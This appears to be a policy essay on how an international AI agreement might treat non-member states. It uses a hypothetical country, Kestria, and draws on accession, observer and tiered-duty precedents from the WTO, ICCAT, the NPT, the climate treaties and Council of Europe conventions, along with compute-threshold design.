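The commission reviews each state's status every year and renews it by default, but can revoke it if the state has broken the rules. A state that complies can therefore keep the status indefinitely, and Taiwan has held it for many years. The review gives members regular leverage over these states' conduct without forcing them to join, which some could not do anyway.

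### Observers at the World Trade Organization

The WTO, by contrast, expects its observers to become members. According to a list of observers it published in 2006, all except the Holy See must start accession negotiations within five years. The rule can work as intended. When Turkmenistan became an observer in July 2020, the WTO recorded the understanding that it would apply for membership within five years, and it applied after 16 months.

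However, starting negotiations is much easier than finishing them. A comparison with the WTO's accession report (2022) shows that of the 32 observers on the 2006 list, 14 had become members by the end of 2021 and 17 were still applicants. The other observer was the Holy See.

At the end of 2021, the WTO had 23 applicants for membership, all of them still observers. Their accessions had been open for almost 19 years on average. The WTO classed eight of the accessions as inactive, and five of those eight applicants had never had a formal meeting with the members. Andorra's only meeting was in 1999. In March 2026, 22 accessions were open, according to the EU-Africa Chamber's *China Round Table looks at benefits of World Trade Organization (WTO) accession*.

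Some delays are not the applicant's fault. Iran applied in July 1996, but the members did not set up a group to examine its application until May 2005. Iran submitted a description of its trade policy in 2009 and answered the members' questions in 2011. Ten years later, the group still had no chair and had not met. In other cases, war or political upheaval stopped the work.

Some applicants resume talks after long delays. ENA's *WTO Director-General Praises Ethiopia's Progress in Accession Talks* reported that Ethiopia applied in 2003 and aimed to finish in 2026. Expelling it for being slow would have been a mistake. But a deadline that a state can meet by filing an application, and that nobody enforces afterwards, mainly encourages states to apply rather than to finish joining. It is unclear whether the rule brought in any of the 14 new members, since they may have wanted to join anyway.

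### Whether the status should expire

If the twelve gave Kestria five years to open membership talks, it could apply in the fifth year and then do nothing, as several WTO observers have done. A stricter deadline for completing membership would be worse, because a state willing to keep a useful set of rules but not to admit inspectors would lose its reason to keep any. Kestria could also be penalized for delays the members caused, for example by failing to appoint a chair.

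A yearly review like ICCAT's is probably a better fit. It covers whether Kestria has done what it promised in the past year, which Kestria can control, and does not cover membership. The drawback is that someone has to prepare the review and a small ministry has to answer it, so the same form should serve for the review and the compute register.

The drafters also have to decide what happens if the members cannot agree. If the twelve decide by consensus and the status continues until they revoke it, one ally of Kestria can keep it in place after a serious breach. Requiring them to renew it instead would let one rival end it even if Kestria has done nothing wrong. The drafters can avoid both problems by continuing the status automatically and letting two-thirds of the members (eight of the twelve) revoke it for a breach that they name. Even so, members may be reluctant to vote against a state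 that buys their chips.

### Which benefits it should carry

Kestria already receives incident warnings under the baseline, so the status does not need to include them. Attendance and training are easy to grant, but the benefits Kestria wants most, advanced chips and access to powerful models, are difficult to grant.

The members can take back some benefits more easily than others. They can cancel a training course or cut off a cloud account within a day. But a chip, once delivered, works for years, and nobody can reliably recall a model after someone has copied its weights. It would therefore make sense to offer Kestria remote access first and hardware later, if at all. India's exemption also shows why the text should name the breaches that stop each benefit. Otherwise the members have to argue about the consequences during a crisis, and companies with contracts to lose will join in.

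The critics' worry about Indian uranium applies to chips too. Suppose Kestria owns 10,000 advanced chips and uses 8,000 of them for its hospitals and banks, which leaves 2,000 for other work. The members sell it another 8,000 on the condition that only hospitals and banks use them. Kestria complies by moving those services to the new chips, which frees all 10,000 of its old ones for other work, including a large training run. Inspectors who checked only the new chips would find nothing wrong. The members should instead base their sales on Kestria's total, which requires a compute register that also covers the older facilities.

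Generous benefits for non-members also make membership less attractive. ICCAT addresses this by charging non-members about half what members pay and letting only members vote. That may keep membership attractive enough when members regularly vote on something valuable, such as catch limits, but a vote on an AI agreement's technical annexes may not be worth much to a state in Kestria's position.

### Whether the baseline should come first

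A state that has not promised to warn others about incidents should not receive chips or model access through the agreement. Kestria would have less reason to accept the four duties if it could get these benefits without them. The members should state this condition openly, and make clear that taking the intermediate status, like accepting the baseline, does not count as applying for membership.

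The case for requiring the baseline before a state may attend meetings is much weaker. This requirement would keep out governments that reject every text on AI, possibly including the most powerful ones. Members give up little by letting such a government listen to most of their discussions, and its officials may learn that the rules are less threatening than they had assumed. The climate agreements take this approach. Members would still need closed sessions for information about particular weaknesses or companies, because any state in the room could exploit it.

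A promise may not be enough to earn the more valuable benefits. India began receiving nuclear imports years before its Additional Protocol took effect, whereas ICCAT asks applicants for their data before granting them anything. The twelve could require Kestria to file its register and answer test messages for a year before it gains access to models. A poor state might fail such a test only because it has nobody trained to do the work, so training should be available as soon as a state accepts the baseline.

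## Giving members different duties inside one agreement

The twelve parties could also admit Kestria as a full member with a vote, rather than create a separate status for it, and give it lighter duties than the members that host leading AI developers. Kestria might prefer this, since it could then vote on the rules it has promised to follow. But the agreement would need a rule for deciding which duties each state has, and that rule may stay in force long after the facts behind it have changed.

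Negotiators can sort states by a fixed date, a list of names or a measured threshold. They can also give every state the same basic duty and let each decide how much to promise.

### The fixed date in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The NPT, which took effect in 1970, has two classes of party. The United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), the United Kingdom, France and China count as nuclear-weapon states because they had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, the cut-off date in Article IX. Every other state can join only as a non-nuclear-weapon state, even if it has built nuclear weapons since then.

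| Article | Duties of the five nuclear-weapon states | Duties and rights of the other parties |
|---|---|---|
| I | Not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or help other states to get them | None |
| II | None | Not to make or acquire nuclear weapons |
| III | To export nuclear material to other states only under safeguards | The same, and to accept safeguards on all their own peaceful nuclear material |
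| IV | To help share peaceful nuclear technology | The same, with a right to use the technology |
| V | To share any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions | A right to those benefits, which is now a dead letter |
| VI | To negotiate in good faith on disarmament | The same |

Article I in UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)* forbids transfers "to any recipient whatsoever", so it covers allies and private groups as well as rivals. Articles I and II are the core of the draft, according to a declassified American explanation held by the National Security Archive.

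The other articles make up the rest of the bargain. Besides civilian technology, the states that gave up the weapon expected progress towards disarmament.

A past cutoff date suits this bargain because membership of the smaller class is a privilege. If the treaty had let any state with a bomb keep it, a government could have gained the privilege by building one. The treaty instead required a state to have tested a weapon before 1967, so no new state could qualify.

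The disadvantage of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's fixed cutoff is that it leaves no realistic place for a nuclear-armed state that had not tested a device before 1967. India, which first tested one in 1974, has stayed outside, as have Pakistan and Israel. South Africa joined in 1991, but only after dismantling its six weapons. Changing the cutoff is close to impossible, because an amendment needs a majority of all parties, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every party then on the IAEA's board.

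Many non-nuclear states complain that the five nuclear-weapon states have not kept their side of the bargain, which is to pursue disarmament. Article VI requires negotiations but sets no deadline for finishing them. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that states must also conclude the negotiations, but they have not done so. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

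The five nuclear-weapon states can answer that the world's warheads have fallen from around 70,000 in the mid-1980s to about 12,000 now. But most of that fall came from American and Russian cuts around and after the end of the Cold War, and it is hard to say how much Article VI contributed. Governments that feel cheated are also less willing to accept stricter inspections. If an AI agreement gives some states a privilege, it should specify what those states must do in return and by when.

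### The named lists in the climate convention

The UN climate convention sets general duties for every party and heavier ones for the states that its annexes named in 1992. Annex I lists the industrialised countries, including Russia and much of eastern Europe. Annex II lists only the richer ones, which must also help pay for climate action in developing countries.

The Kyoto Protocol built on this division. It set binding emissions targets for nearly all the Annex I states and none for other states. Together, the states with targets were to cut their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level over 2008–2012. Within that total, the European Union accepted a cut of 8% and Japan 6%, while Iceland could increase its emissions by 10%.

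The list made sense in 1992. The listed countries produced about two-thirds of the world's carbon dioxide from fossil fuels, had caused most of the earlier build-up and could best afford to act. Developing countries would probably not have accepted a treaty that gave them the same duties. The list was also easy to apply, because nobody had to measure anything to know which countries were on it.

Between 1990 and 2012, China's carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels roughly quadrupled, and the share of the world total emitted by the states listed in Annex I fell to around two-fifths. South Korea and Mexico joined the OECD in the 1990s without joining Annex I, and Singapore and Qatar grew rich without joining it either.

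The convention does allow changes to the lists, but only with the approval of the state concerned. In 1998, the parties added several European states, mainly successors of Czechoslovakia and Yugoslavia. Since then, only three states have moved towards the heavier duties:

- Kazakhstan volunteered in 2000 and has counted as an Annex I state under the Kyoto Protocol since 2009, though the convention's own list still does not include it;
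- Malta joined Annex I in 2010;
- Cyprus joined it in 2013.

Malta and Cyprus were already bound by EU climate law, so the change required little more of them. Kazakhstan's emissions had collapsed with the Soviet economy, which made a target based on 1990 fairly easy to meet. None of the three is an example of a fast-growing economy accepting a painful obligation. Turkey sought fewer duties, and in 2001 the parties agreed to its request to be removed from Annex II.

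The states that stayed in the protocol through the first period met their targets, although some bought credits and the former communist countries had made most of their cuts before 1997. But Canada withdrew, and Japan, New Zealand and Russia took no target for the second period, from 2013 to 2020. The states that did take one produced only about 15% of world emissions, so cutting their emissions by a fifth would have reduced the world total by 3%. The amendment containing these targets did not take effect until 31 December 2020, the last day of the period.

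An old list can also be hard to get rid of. The Paris Agreement requires "developed country" parties to report on the finance they provide but doesn't define the term. In July 2026, the agreement's compliance committee (PAICC) had still not settled which states the term covers, according to its *Report on the 17th meeting* (2026). Some members think a state's description of itself should decide, while others would use Annex II, a list from 1992.

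### A common duty with the content left open

The Paris Agreement applies its main duty to every party instead of to a list of countries. Each party must submit a national climate plan, called a nationally determined contribution (NDC), and renew it every five years. Governments decide what to put in their plans, but each new plan is supposed to go further than the last and reflect the country's "highest possible ambition".

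This approach drew in almost every state, including the United States and China, which had no binding targets under Kyoto. Keeping them to the timetable has been much harder. Of the 195 parties, 13 submitted their third round of plans by the deadline of 10 February 2025, and those that missed it produced 83% of world emissions (Dunne, 2025, *95% of countries miss UN deadline to submit 2035 climate pledges*). Only five had met the previous deadline, in February 2020.

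| Date | Parties that had filed a new plan |
|---|---|
| 10 February 2025 (the deadline) | 13 |
| 30 September 2025 | 64 |
| 9 November 2025 | 113 |
| 31 December 2025 | 128 |
| 10 July 2026 | 149 |
| 31 August 2026 | 154 |

The figures for autumn 2025 come from UNFCCC's *Message to parties and observers NDC synthesis report update*, and the count for the end of that year comes from UNDP. The latest official count, reported in WAM's *UN Climate Change reports show Paris Agreement supporting whole-of-economy approaches* (2026), is 154 parties, about 79% of the current 194. These parties filed 127 plans because the European Union and its 27 member states share one. Around 30 states had no new plan in the autumn of 2026, according to UA.News' *Paris Agreement Committee names three countries without NDCs*. Most of them have low emissions, but they include Argentina, Egypt and Vietnam.

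The deadline seems to have mattered less than the annual climate conference. UNDP counted 53 parties that filed in November 2025 alone, as the conference approached. Some governments had practical reasons for being late. Dunne noted that EU officials told reporters their procedure for approving laws made the February date "basically impossible". Indian officials, however, said they were in "no hurry".

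A late state faces little pressure. The Paris Agreement's compliance committee opened 208 cases in 2025 over missing plans and reports, according to UNFCCC's *Paris Agreement Implementation and Compliance Committee* (2026), but it describes itself as non-punitive. Its strongest step so far has been to name the Democratic Republic of the Congo, North Korea and Senegal, which had ignored all its letters. A state that is late with a new plan is also still treated as having one, because its old plan counts until its period ends. On that basis, the committee found in July 2026 that all 194 parties had a plan in force.

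The agreement is also more lenient towards poor states on reporting. Least developed countries and small island states may decide when to report on their progress, while the other parties have a fixed deadline. By July 2026, 105 of the 119 parties with the deadline (88%) had filed everything required of them, while 28 of the 75 parties without it (37%) had filed a progress report. Part of the difference must be due to a lack of staff and money, but it also seems that poor states often put off reporting when they have the choice. If an AI agreement lets poor states use a simplified reporting form, it should therefore still make that form compulsory.

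The content of the plans is more disappointing. According to The Straits Times' *World’s climate pledges would cut emissions a tenth of what’s needed*, the new plans would bring global emissions 6% below their 2019 level by 2035. Limiting warming to 1.5°C would require a cut of about 60%, and staying below 2°C would require 37%. *The new NDCs for 2035* (2026), from the Dutch environmental assessment agency PBL, found that only five plans fit a 1.5°C path, although more fit a 2°C path.

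The requirement that each national climate pledge go further than the last has not closed this gap. The International Energy Agency found that the latest round of pledges doesn't imply faster annual emissions cuts than the one before (*The new round of NDCs does not imply stronger annual emissions reductions*). A government can satisfy the wording by pledging slightly lower emissions for a later year.

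Negotiators could have required national plans to be more comparable, but this is difficult once states are used to choosing for themselves. At the November 2026 climate conference in Türkiye, they again failed to agree on guidance about the features of these plans (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026, *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*). The subject will be on the next session's agenda.

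A Kyoto-style treaty with a longer list might have achieved more on paper, but the United States, China and India probably would not have joined it. Critics of the Paris Agreement should compare it with a treaty those states would have accepted.

An AI agreement could use the same method. Each party would file a plan for governing advanced AI and renew it every two years, and the United States and China might accept this more readily than inspections. But the plans could vary widely, from a detailed licensing law to a single page saying that the government trusts its companies. Before anyone joins, the twelve should agree on a few items that every plan must include, such as who can order a developer to stop a training run and how quickly.

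### A list of frontier states from 2023

Suppose the twelve had written their treaty in 2023 and named the United States, the United Kingdom and China as "frontier states". These three must test their most capable models before release, admit inspectors and report large training runs. Kestria joins as an ordinary member and has only the four baseline duties. In 2028, a leading developer moves its headquarters and its largest training runs to Kestria.

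Kestria, where the developer has moved, has almost no duties regarding the developer's models because it is not on the list. The other members can ask Kestria to accept a place on the list, but if they copied the climate convention's rule, it can refuse, and it now has a reason to because it has an industry to defend. The United Kingdom would stay on the list even if it had no developers left.

A fixed date would do no better, because if the heavier duties applied only to states that had a leading developer before 1 January 2024, Kestria would escape them permanently. The drafters could instead use the date to grant a privilege, as the NPT does, by letting only those earlier states develop frontier models. Kestria would then have to turn the developer away. But many governments would never sign such a treaty, and Pakistan's warning at the UN in September 2026 suggests they would call it gatekeeping.

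If a threshold determined each member's duties, the members wouldn't have to agree on anything new when the developer moved to Kestria. Suppose the treaty gives the heavier duties to any member where a developer trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Kestria takes on those duties when the first training run there exceeds the threshold, and no other member has to accuse it of anything. If the developer later leaves, the duties can end once no model above the threshold remains in Kestria.

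The drafters would still have to decide which state is responsible for a developer. The developer might register its company in Kestria but rent its chips in Norway. Kestria's courts can demand the company's documents, but only Norway can let inspectors into the building where the chips are. Both states should probably have duties, each for what it controls. Otherwise a company could choose where to register or where to rent chips, depending on which of the two the treaty used to assign responsibility.

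Kestria would also need time to prepare, since it has nobody who can test a frontier model or supervise a run. If its duties began only when a run passed 10²⁶ FLOP, the model would be nearly finished before Kestria had hired anyone to do this work. The compute register can give an earlier warning. A facility with 25,000 H100 chips running at half their peak speed would reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about three months. The treaty could therefore have preparations start when construction of a facility that size begins, usually long before the first run.

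A threshold also has a political advantage, since it does not label any country. Kestria's parliament might object to foreigners adding the country to a list, but it could accept a rule that also applies to the United States. The disadvantage is that a government can't know in advance what it has agreed to. A small state may sign because it is far below the threshold, and then have to accept inspectors when one company's decision puts it over.

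### How efficient training undercuts a threshold

Compute is convenient to measure, but governments care about what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from less compute. For example, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, used 37 billion parameters at a time and learned from 14.8 trillion tokens, or pieces of text. The usual estimate of training compute is six times the product of these two numbers, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is about a third of 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. Yet on many standard tests, V3 did about as well as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

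The table shows how quickly a fixed threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP would become outdated if the compute needed for a given level of ability fell by two-thirds each year. This rate is only illustrative, since the true rate is uncertain and differs between abilities.

| Years after the treaty | Compute needed to match a model that took 10²⁶ FLOP at the start | Threshold if it never changes | Threshold if it halves every year |
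|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 10²⁶ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ |

After three years, a developer in Kestria could match the original model with a twenty-seventh of the compute and remain far below the fixed threshold. The new model would fall below the threshold even if the threshold halved every year.

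Whether the compute threshold should fall depends on what the heavier duties are for. It has to rise if they are meant for whoever is at the frontier, because the leaders keep using more compute. But if the duties are meant to cover any model that could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon, the threshold has to fall as training becomes more efficient. It will then cover more states every year, including some that can't afford the duties. Because one threshold can't serve both purposes, the twelve would need a high one for duties such as admitting inspectors to the largest training runs, and a lower one for cheaper duties such as a safety test before release.

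They could also set a threshold on capability instead of compute, such as a score on a test of hacking skill. This is closer to what matters, and developers cannot get around it by training more efficiently. But a model can be tested only after it has been trained, and developers have an incentive to hide what it can do. Tests also become outdated, and Kestria has no laboratory to run them.

Compute and test results work better together. Models above a compute threshold would have to be tested, and the results would determine which states take on the heavier duties. A vote could bring in a model below the threshold that performs surprisingly well. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as a systemic risk and can change that threshold.

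States have no Commission above them, so a treaty needs its own way to make such decisions. If each member could object to a new threshold and keep the old one, Kestria would object as soon as it had a developer to protect, and the threshold would work like the climate convention's list. It is probably safer for the original treaty to let two-thirds of the members change the threshold for everyone, within set limits. Some governments will refuse to join on those terms, and the twelve would have to decide whether any of them is important enough to be given an exception.

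## Admitting new members step by step

Even after the twelve parties agree on what each member must do, they may disagree about when to let other states in. Some would keep the group small until its rules are working, while others would open it to every state from the start.

### A small core or an open door

The best-known argument for starting with few members comes from the political scientists Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998) in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*. They expect large agreements that started small to have stricter rules than those that started large. In their model, members vote on one rule for everyone, so each reluctant state that joins pulls the rule towards its own preference.

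In an example adapted from *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?* (Gilligan, 2004), eleven states want to limit risky training runs. The strictest state would allow one run a year in each country, the next two, and so on up to eleven. If members decide by majority vote, they choose the limit preferred by the state in the middle, because that limit would beat any other. The limit is therefore six if all eleven states join, but three if only the five strictest do. The table assumes that each country has as many runs as its government would allow, unless the treaty sets a lower limit.

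| Who joins | Limit per member | Runs in all eleven countries | Most runs in any one country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | None | 66 | 11 |
| The five strictest states | 3 | 63 | 11 |
| All eleven states | 6 | 51 | 6 |

The small group has the stricter rule, but the world has more risky runs than if every state had joined the broad treaty. Starting small therefore makes sense only if the broad treaty isn't really available, or if the small one grows into something better. Both are plausible, because reluctant states can refuse to sign after losing the vote, and the five members can keep the limit at three and admit each remaining state once it is ready to accept that limit.

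There is some evidence that trade agreements become less effective as they add members. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* examines the WTO and its predecessor, GATT, both of which seem to have helped trade most when they had the fewest members. But the early members may have had the most to gain from trade, which would produce the same pattern.

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues starts with the United States and China because they lead in AI. These two states would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus. Other states could join the treaty, and a few might later join the Council. In one possible sequence, the two powers begin with a joint declaration and then exchange confidential information about their most important systems. Other countries later use the same reporting formats. A post by the MIRI Technical Governance Team adds that monitoring costs most early on, when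 many states are still outside. If large economies pay for that stage, joining later is cheaper for a small state.

This plan's weakness is that newcomers would have little say. Amendments would take effect as soon as the Executive Council agreed on them, so two governments could rewrite the treaty after Kestria joined. States that had no part in writing a treaty may also organise against it. India has stayed out of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime partly because it had no role in the drafting, and Russia led a campaign for a separate UN treaty, which the General Assembly adopted in December 2024.

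The founders of the main postwar institutions were more open. Kahler, in *Multilateralism with small and large numbers* (1992), describes an "impulse to universality" with fairly low barriers to entry, although states still needed a "ticket of admission". GATT began in 1947 with 23 members, about 60% of the market economies at the time. India was an early member despite being one of the world's most protectionist states.

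Gilligan argues that openness need not weaken the rules. The limit in the eleven-state example rises only because every member must have the same limit. If each state can have its own, a reluctant state can accept a generous limit without loosening anyone else's.

He illustrates this with five polluting states. Without a treaty, four of them would each emit one unit and the fifth would emit two. One of the four proposes a treaty, and every state it invites must accept.

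| | Emissions if the fifth state stays out | Emissions if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| Proposing state | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| Each of the three other cleaner states | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Fifth state | 2.00 | 1.34 |
| Total | 3.47 | 2.18 |

The fifth state cuts its emissions by only a third, but the three others value this enough to accept deeper cuts in return. However, the fifth state would be better off outside the treaty, benefiting from the others' cuts without making any. It joins only because Gilligan assumes that no treaty can start until every invited state accepts, a condition few governments would allow in an AI treaty.

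His argument also works less well for some AI duties. A modest cut in pollution by the fifth state still helps, but a ban on dangerous training is only as effective as its loosest exception allows. Some standards also have to be the same for every member. If members share inspection reports containing companies' secrets, one government's poor security can expose them all.

Registers and incident reports are easier, since a simplified form for Kestria doesn't loosen anyone else's duties. The twelve could probably open membership to every state from the start, with duties that depend on what each state hosts, and give the most sensitive reports only to members that meet a security standard. A few newcomers could not loosen any rule by themselves if doing so took the same two-thirds vote as changing a threshold.

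### From application to membership

The WTO's admission procedure is among the most detailed and the slowest. By January 2018, 36 states and territories had joined through it, according to the Hinrich Foundation's *Join the trade club* (2018), and Comoros and Timor-Leste followed in 2024. Completed accessions have typically taken around ten years, though Kyrgyzstan's took less than three and Kazakhstan's almost twenty.

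To join the WTO, an applicant first sends a letter. An old guide from the American Institute in Taiwan explains that the applicant may be a state or a separate customs territory that runs its own trade policy. Taiwan joined as such a territory in 2002, so other members did not have to recognise it as a state. An AI agreement also needs a way to include Taiwan without settling whether it is a state, because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could declare itself bound and accept inspections without signing, as it already does for nuclear material.

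Members then decide by consensus whether to open negotiations. If they agree, they set up a working party, which any member may join (*WTO Accessions*, from the US Trade Representative). Iran waited almost nine years for this decision.

The applicant next describes its laws and trade policy in a long memorandum, which works like a factual questionnaire. Equatorial Guinea applied in 2007 but did not submit its memorandum until December 2022 (WTO, 2023, *Annual Report 2023*). WTO members reply with written questions. In 2025 alone, Uzbekistan answered more than 200 questions, submitted over 30 documents, and brought 68 legal acts into line with international rules (Ismailov, 2026, *Uzbekistan advances global trade ties with successful WTO talks*).

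While the working party examines these laws, individual members negotiate with the applicant over access to its market. The applicant must offer all members whatever it concedes to one. Ethiopia had signed 11 of 17 such deals by its working party's eighth meeting in November 2026, according to The Rio Times' *Ethiopia's WTO Bid Has 6 Trade Deals Left* (2026). Members then had until 8 December to send written questions about the draft report on Ethiopia's membership terms.

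Once these talks end, the working party adopts a package of documents that contains the applicant's commitments. The Indian Express' *How countries join the WTO* explains that the members as a whole must then approve the package, and that the applicant joins 30 days after notifying the WTO that it has ratified the package. This last stage can be quick. Ministers approved Comoros and Timor-Leste in February 2024, and both were members by the end of August.

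The terms can include a transition period. China, for example, had three years after joining the World Trade Organization in 2001 to let all companies in the country import and export freely. Kestria might accept incident reporting at once but ask for two years to train people who can supervise a large training run. The treaty should set the date when each duty takes effect, since a government that keeps getting extensions effectively has a permanent exemption.

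Technical help is most useful before a state answers the questionnaire, when a small ministry is working out what the questions mean. Outsiders can also help with political disputes. According to a WTO brochure (2015), Switzerland assisted in Russia's accession talks, where the main obstacle at the end was a dispute with Georgia over customs at their border. The chairs of the working parties did similar work for Yemen and Laos.

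Much of the delay comes from applicants. Uzbekistan applied to join the WTO in 1994, but active negotiations began only in 2020, according to 24.KG's *Узбекистан намерен завершить вступление в ВТО в 2026 году*. Members can also be slow. Trend's *Uzbekistan advances WTO membership bid with India agreement* (2026) reports that Uzbekistan and India agreed on market access in 2024 but signed the protocol only in May 2026. Uzbekistan had hoped to finish by March 2026, and its chief negotiator complained that some members were slow to review documents. In November it was still preparing for its working party's 14th meeting (Trend, 2026, *Uzbekistan seeks to accelerate WTO accession negotiations*).

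An AI agreement could not work at this pace. If Kestria had applied when GPT-4 came out in 2023 and waited ten years, it would join in 2033, long after the information in its file about its data centres had gone out of date. Dropping the bilateral deals would save much of the time. Kestria would have no tariffs to negotiate in an AI accession, and separate talks would mainly let each member ask for something unrelated, such as a data-centre contract for one of its companies.

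### Whether newcomers accept more than founders did

WTO applicants often complain that they must accept stricter terms than the founders did. The WTO's founding agreement leaves the terms to negotiation, and an applicant can't demand anything from members in return, so it can only offer more or give up.

China, for example, had to promise to abolish all its export taxes except on a short list of products, although WTO rules generally allow members to tax their exports. When it kept taxes on some raw materials, other members brought a case against it and won. The WTO also notes in its studies of accession protocols that applicants' special obligations have focused more on domestic regulation, which is politically harder to change than a tariff.

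Poor countries have had trouble too. Members adopted guidelines in 2002 to make entry easier for the least developed countries, but Nepal, Cambodia and Cape Verde benefited too little from them, according to a paper from the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation. In 2012, members added numerical benchmarks, such as an average ceiling of 50% on farm tariffs. A small ministry can resist further demands much more easily by pointing to a number like that than by pointing to a promise of restraint.

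Members can reply that a newcomer should give something in return for immediate access to markets that they spent decades negotiating to open. Some governments also want strict terms. Ethiopia's trade minister called membership an "international, legally binding anchor" for reforms, which a later government would then find harder to reverse. The WTO brochure advertises that foreign investment in Cambodia had risen by 565% since it joined, though that does not show how much of the rise membership caused.

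The argument about accumulated benefits is weaker for a new AI agreement, because its founders will not have spent decades building them up. Kestria should have the same duties, apart from their dates, as a founder that hosts similar facilities. An exception might be reasonable for an applicant that has hidden a large data centre, since members would need extra inspections before they could trust its register.

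### Joining Council of Europe treaties by invitation

Accession can be much faster when everyone accepts the same text, as under the Budapest Convention. A non-European government that did not help draft the convention writes to the Council of Europe, normally once it has a cybercrime law or an advanced draft of one. The existing parties must all consent, as under the newer AI convention, and the Committee of Ministers then issues an invitation. Brazil was invited in December 2019 and acceded in November 2022. Domestic politics can still cause long delays, as in the Philippines, which took about seven years, from 2011 to 2018.

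An invited state may attend meetings of the convention's committee as an observer and can get training for its police, prosecutors and judges. Invitations now lapse after five years, which is sensible because the applicant's law may have changed by then and its government can ask again. More than 20 states outside Europe have joined.

Convention 108, the Council of Europe's 1981 treaty on data protection, had a much slower start with outside states. Its text always allowed them to join by invitation, but for more than twenty years nobody promoted this option and no outside state joined. In 2008, the Committee of Ministers began to encourage applications from states with suitable laws. Uruguay was the first to join, in 2013, and Argentina, Cabo Verde, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Senegal and Tunisia had followed by the end of 2019.

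A protocol adopted in 2018 to modernise the convention would add a useful step. Before any new accession, a committee of the parties would write an opinion on the applicant's level of data protection. Kestria would probably prefer a single committee opinion over negotiating separately with every member. However, a review of written laws suits data protection better than frontier AI, where members also need to know what is in the data centres.

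### How one objection can block an applicant

Unanimity becomes harder to achieve as a group grows. Suppose each member has a 2% chance of objecting to an applicant and decides independently of the others. With *n* members, the chance that nobody objects is 0.98 to the power *n*. The table also shows this chance when each member's probability of objecting is 1% or 5%.

| Members | Applicant succeeds if each member objects 1% of the time | 2% of the time | 5% of the time |
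|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 89% | 78% | 54% |
| 24 | 79% | 62% | 29% |
| 60 | 55% | 30% | 5% |

If admission requires unanimity and each member independently has a 2% chance of objecting, an applicant would probably get into a group of 24 but probably fail in a group of 60. If two-thirds of the members were enough, the same applicant would be almost certain to get in. Members who prefer unanimity should therefore expect it to make admission harder each time they admit someone.

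The independence assumption is unrealistic, though, because most governments have no strong view on most applicants and allies tend to follow one another. For the 166-member WTO, the formula gives an applicant about a 3.5% chance of admission, yet 38 have joined. If 60 members belonged to six blocs of ten that always acted together, and each bloc objected 2% of the time, an applicant would succeed 89% of the time, compared with 30% if the members acted independently.

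Rivalry has the opposite effect, because a rival that objects this year will probably object next year for the same reason. If objections were instead independent and random, an applicant that failed in the group of 24 could try again, and its overall chance of admission after three attempts would be about 94%.

India applied to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group in May 2016, eight years after the group had exempted it from its main export rule. If each of the group's 48 members had independently had a 2% chance of blocking the application, India would have had a 38% chance of admission. Its actual chance was close to zero because China objected. China argued that the group should first agree on how to treat all states outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and some other members also wanted criteria before a decision. Pakistan, which is close to China, had applied a few days after India.

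The demand for common criteria had some merit, because admitting India alone would have let it block Pakistan permanently. But the demand also let China keep a rival out without directly rejecting its application. A former chair circulated a list of possible commitments for both applicants in late 2016, but the members have still not admitted either.

Members can also object for reasons unrelated to the subject of the agreement. In 2015, Italy reportedly held up India's entry into the missile regime because of a dispute over two Italian marines whom India had accused of killing fishermen. India joined the following year, after the marines' situation had eased.

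### Keeping an application moving

Published criteria make it easier to tell a genuine concern from a political one. The twelve could require any member that objects to name, in writing, the criterion that the applicant fails. Italy could hardly have cited a criterion about missiles in the marines' case. Members need to agree on these criteria in the original treaty, before anyone knows who will apply. If they wait for the first difficult applicant, one of that applicant's rivals can use the negotiation over criteria to delay the decision, much as happened to India.

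Deadlines should apply to members as well as applicants. Members might have 30 days to appoint a chair and 60 days to send questions about the file. If they did not appoint a chair in time, the secretariat would choose one. Late questions could still be answered but would not stop the procedure. The whole review could then take about a year. Deadlines could lead members to rush the examination of a state with something to hide, so inspectors should be able to ask for one extension if the applicant has refused them information.

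If consensus fails, a supermajority vote can still admit a new member. The WTO's founding agreement allows two-thirds of the members to approve an accession, but since late 1995 members have sought consensus and avoided votes. If a government has to propose the vote, it may never happen, because no government wants to be the one that breaks with custom. The AI treaty should instead schedule the vote automatically, for example 90 days after consensus has failed. Eight of the twelve votes would then be enough to admit Kestria.

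Outvoting a powerful member could drive it out of the agreement, and Kestria's membership would not be worth that loss. The WTO partly addresses this problem with its non-application rule, which lets a member decline to apply the agreement between itself and a newcomer. Turkey did this when Armenia joined in 2003. An AI treaty could let a member withhold its confidential reports from a rival it had voted against. It should not let that member withhold incident warnings, which the baseline guarantees to everyone.

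An applicant can also start following the rules before members decide on its application. When Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, it declared that it would apply the convention provisionally for the month before the treaty took effect for it, and inspectors were in the country by 1 October. Kestria could keep its register and admit visitors while the members considered its application, which would give the members better evidence than any questionnaire. But a government that has the duties without a vote will lose patience, so the arrangement should end after a year unless Kestria renews it.

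### What an AI accession file should contain

The file will contain information that Kestria would not want to make public, such as the location and security of its data centres. If its application fails, the members will still have seen this information. Kestria could therefore begin with totals and give exact locations only after the members have found no serious problem with its laws. It should also be able to let only a few named inspectors see the most sensitive pages.

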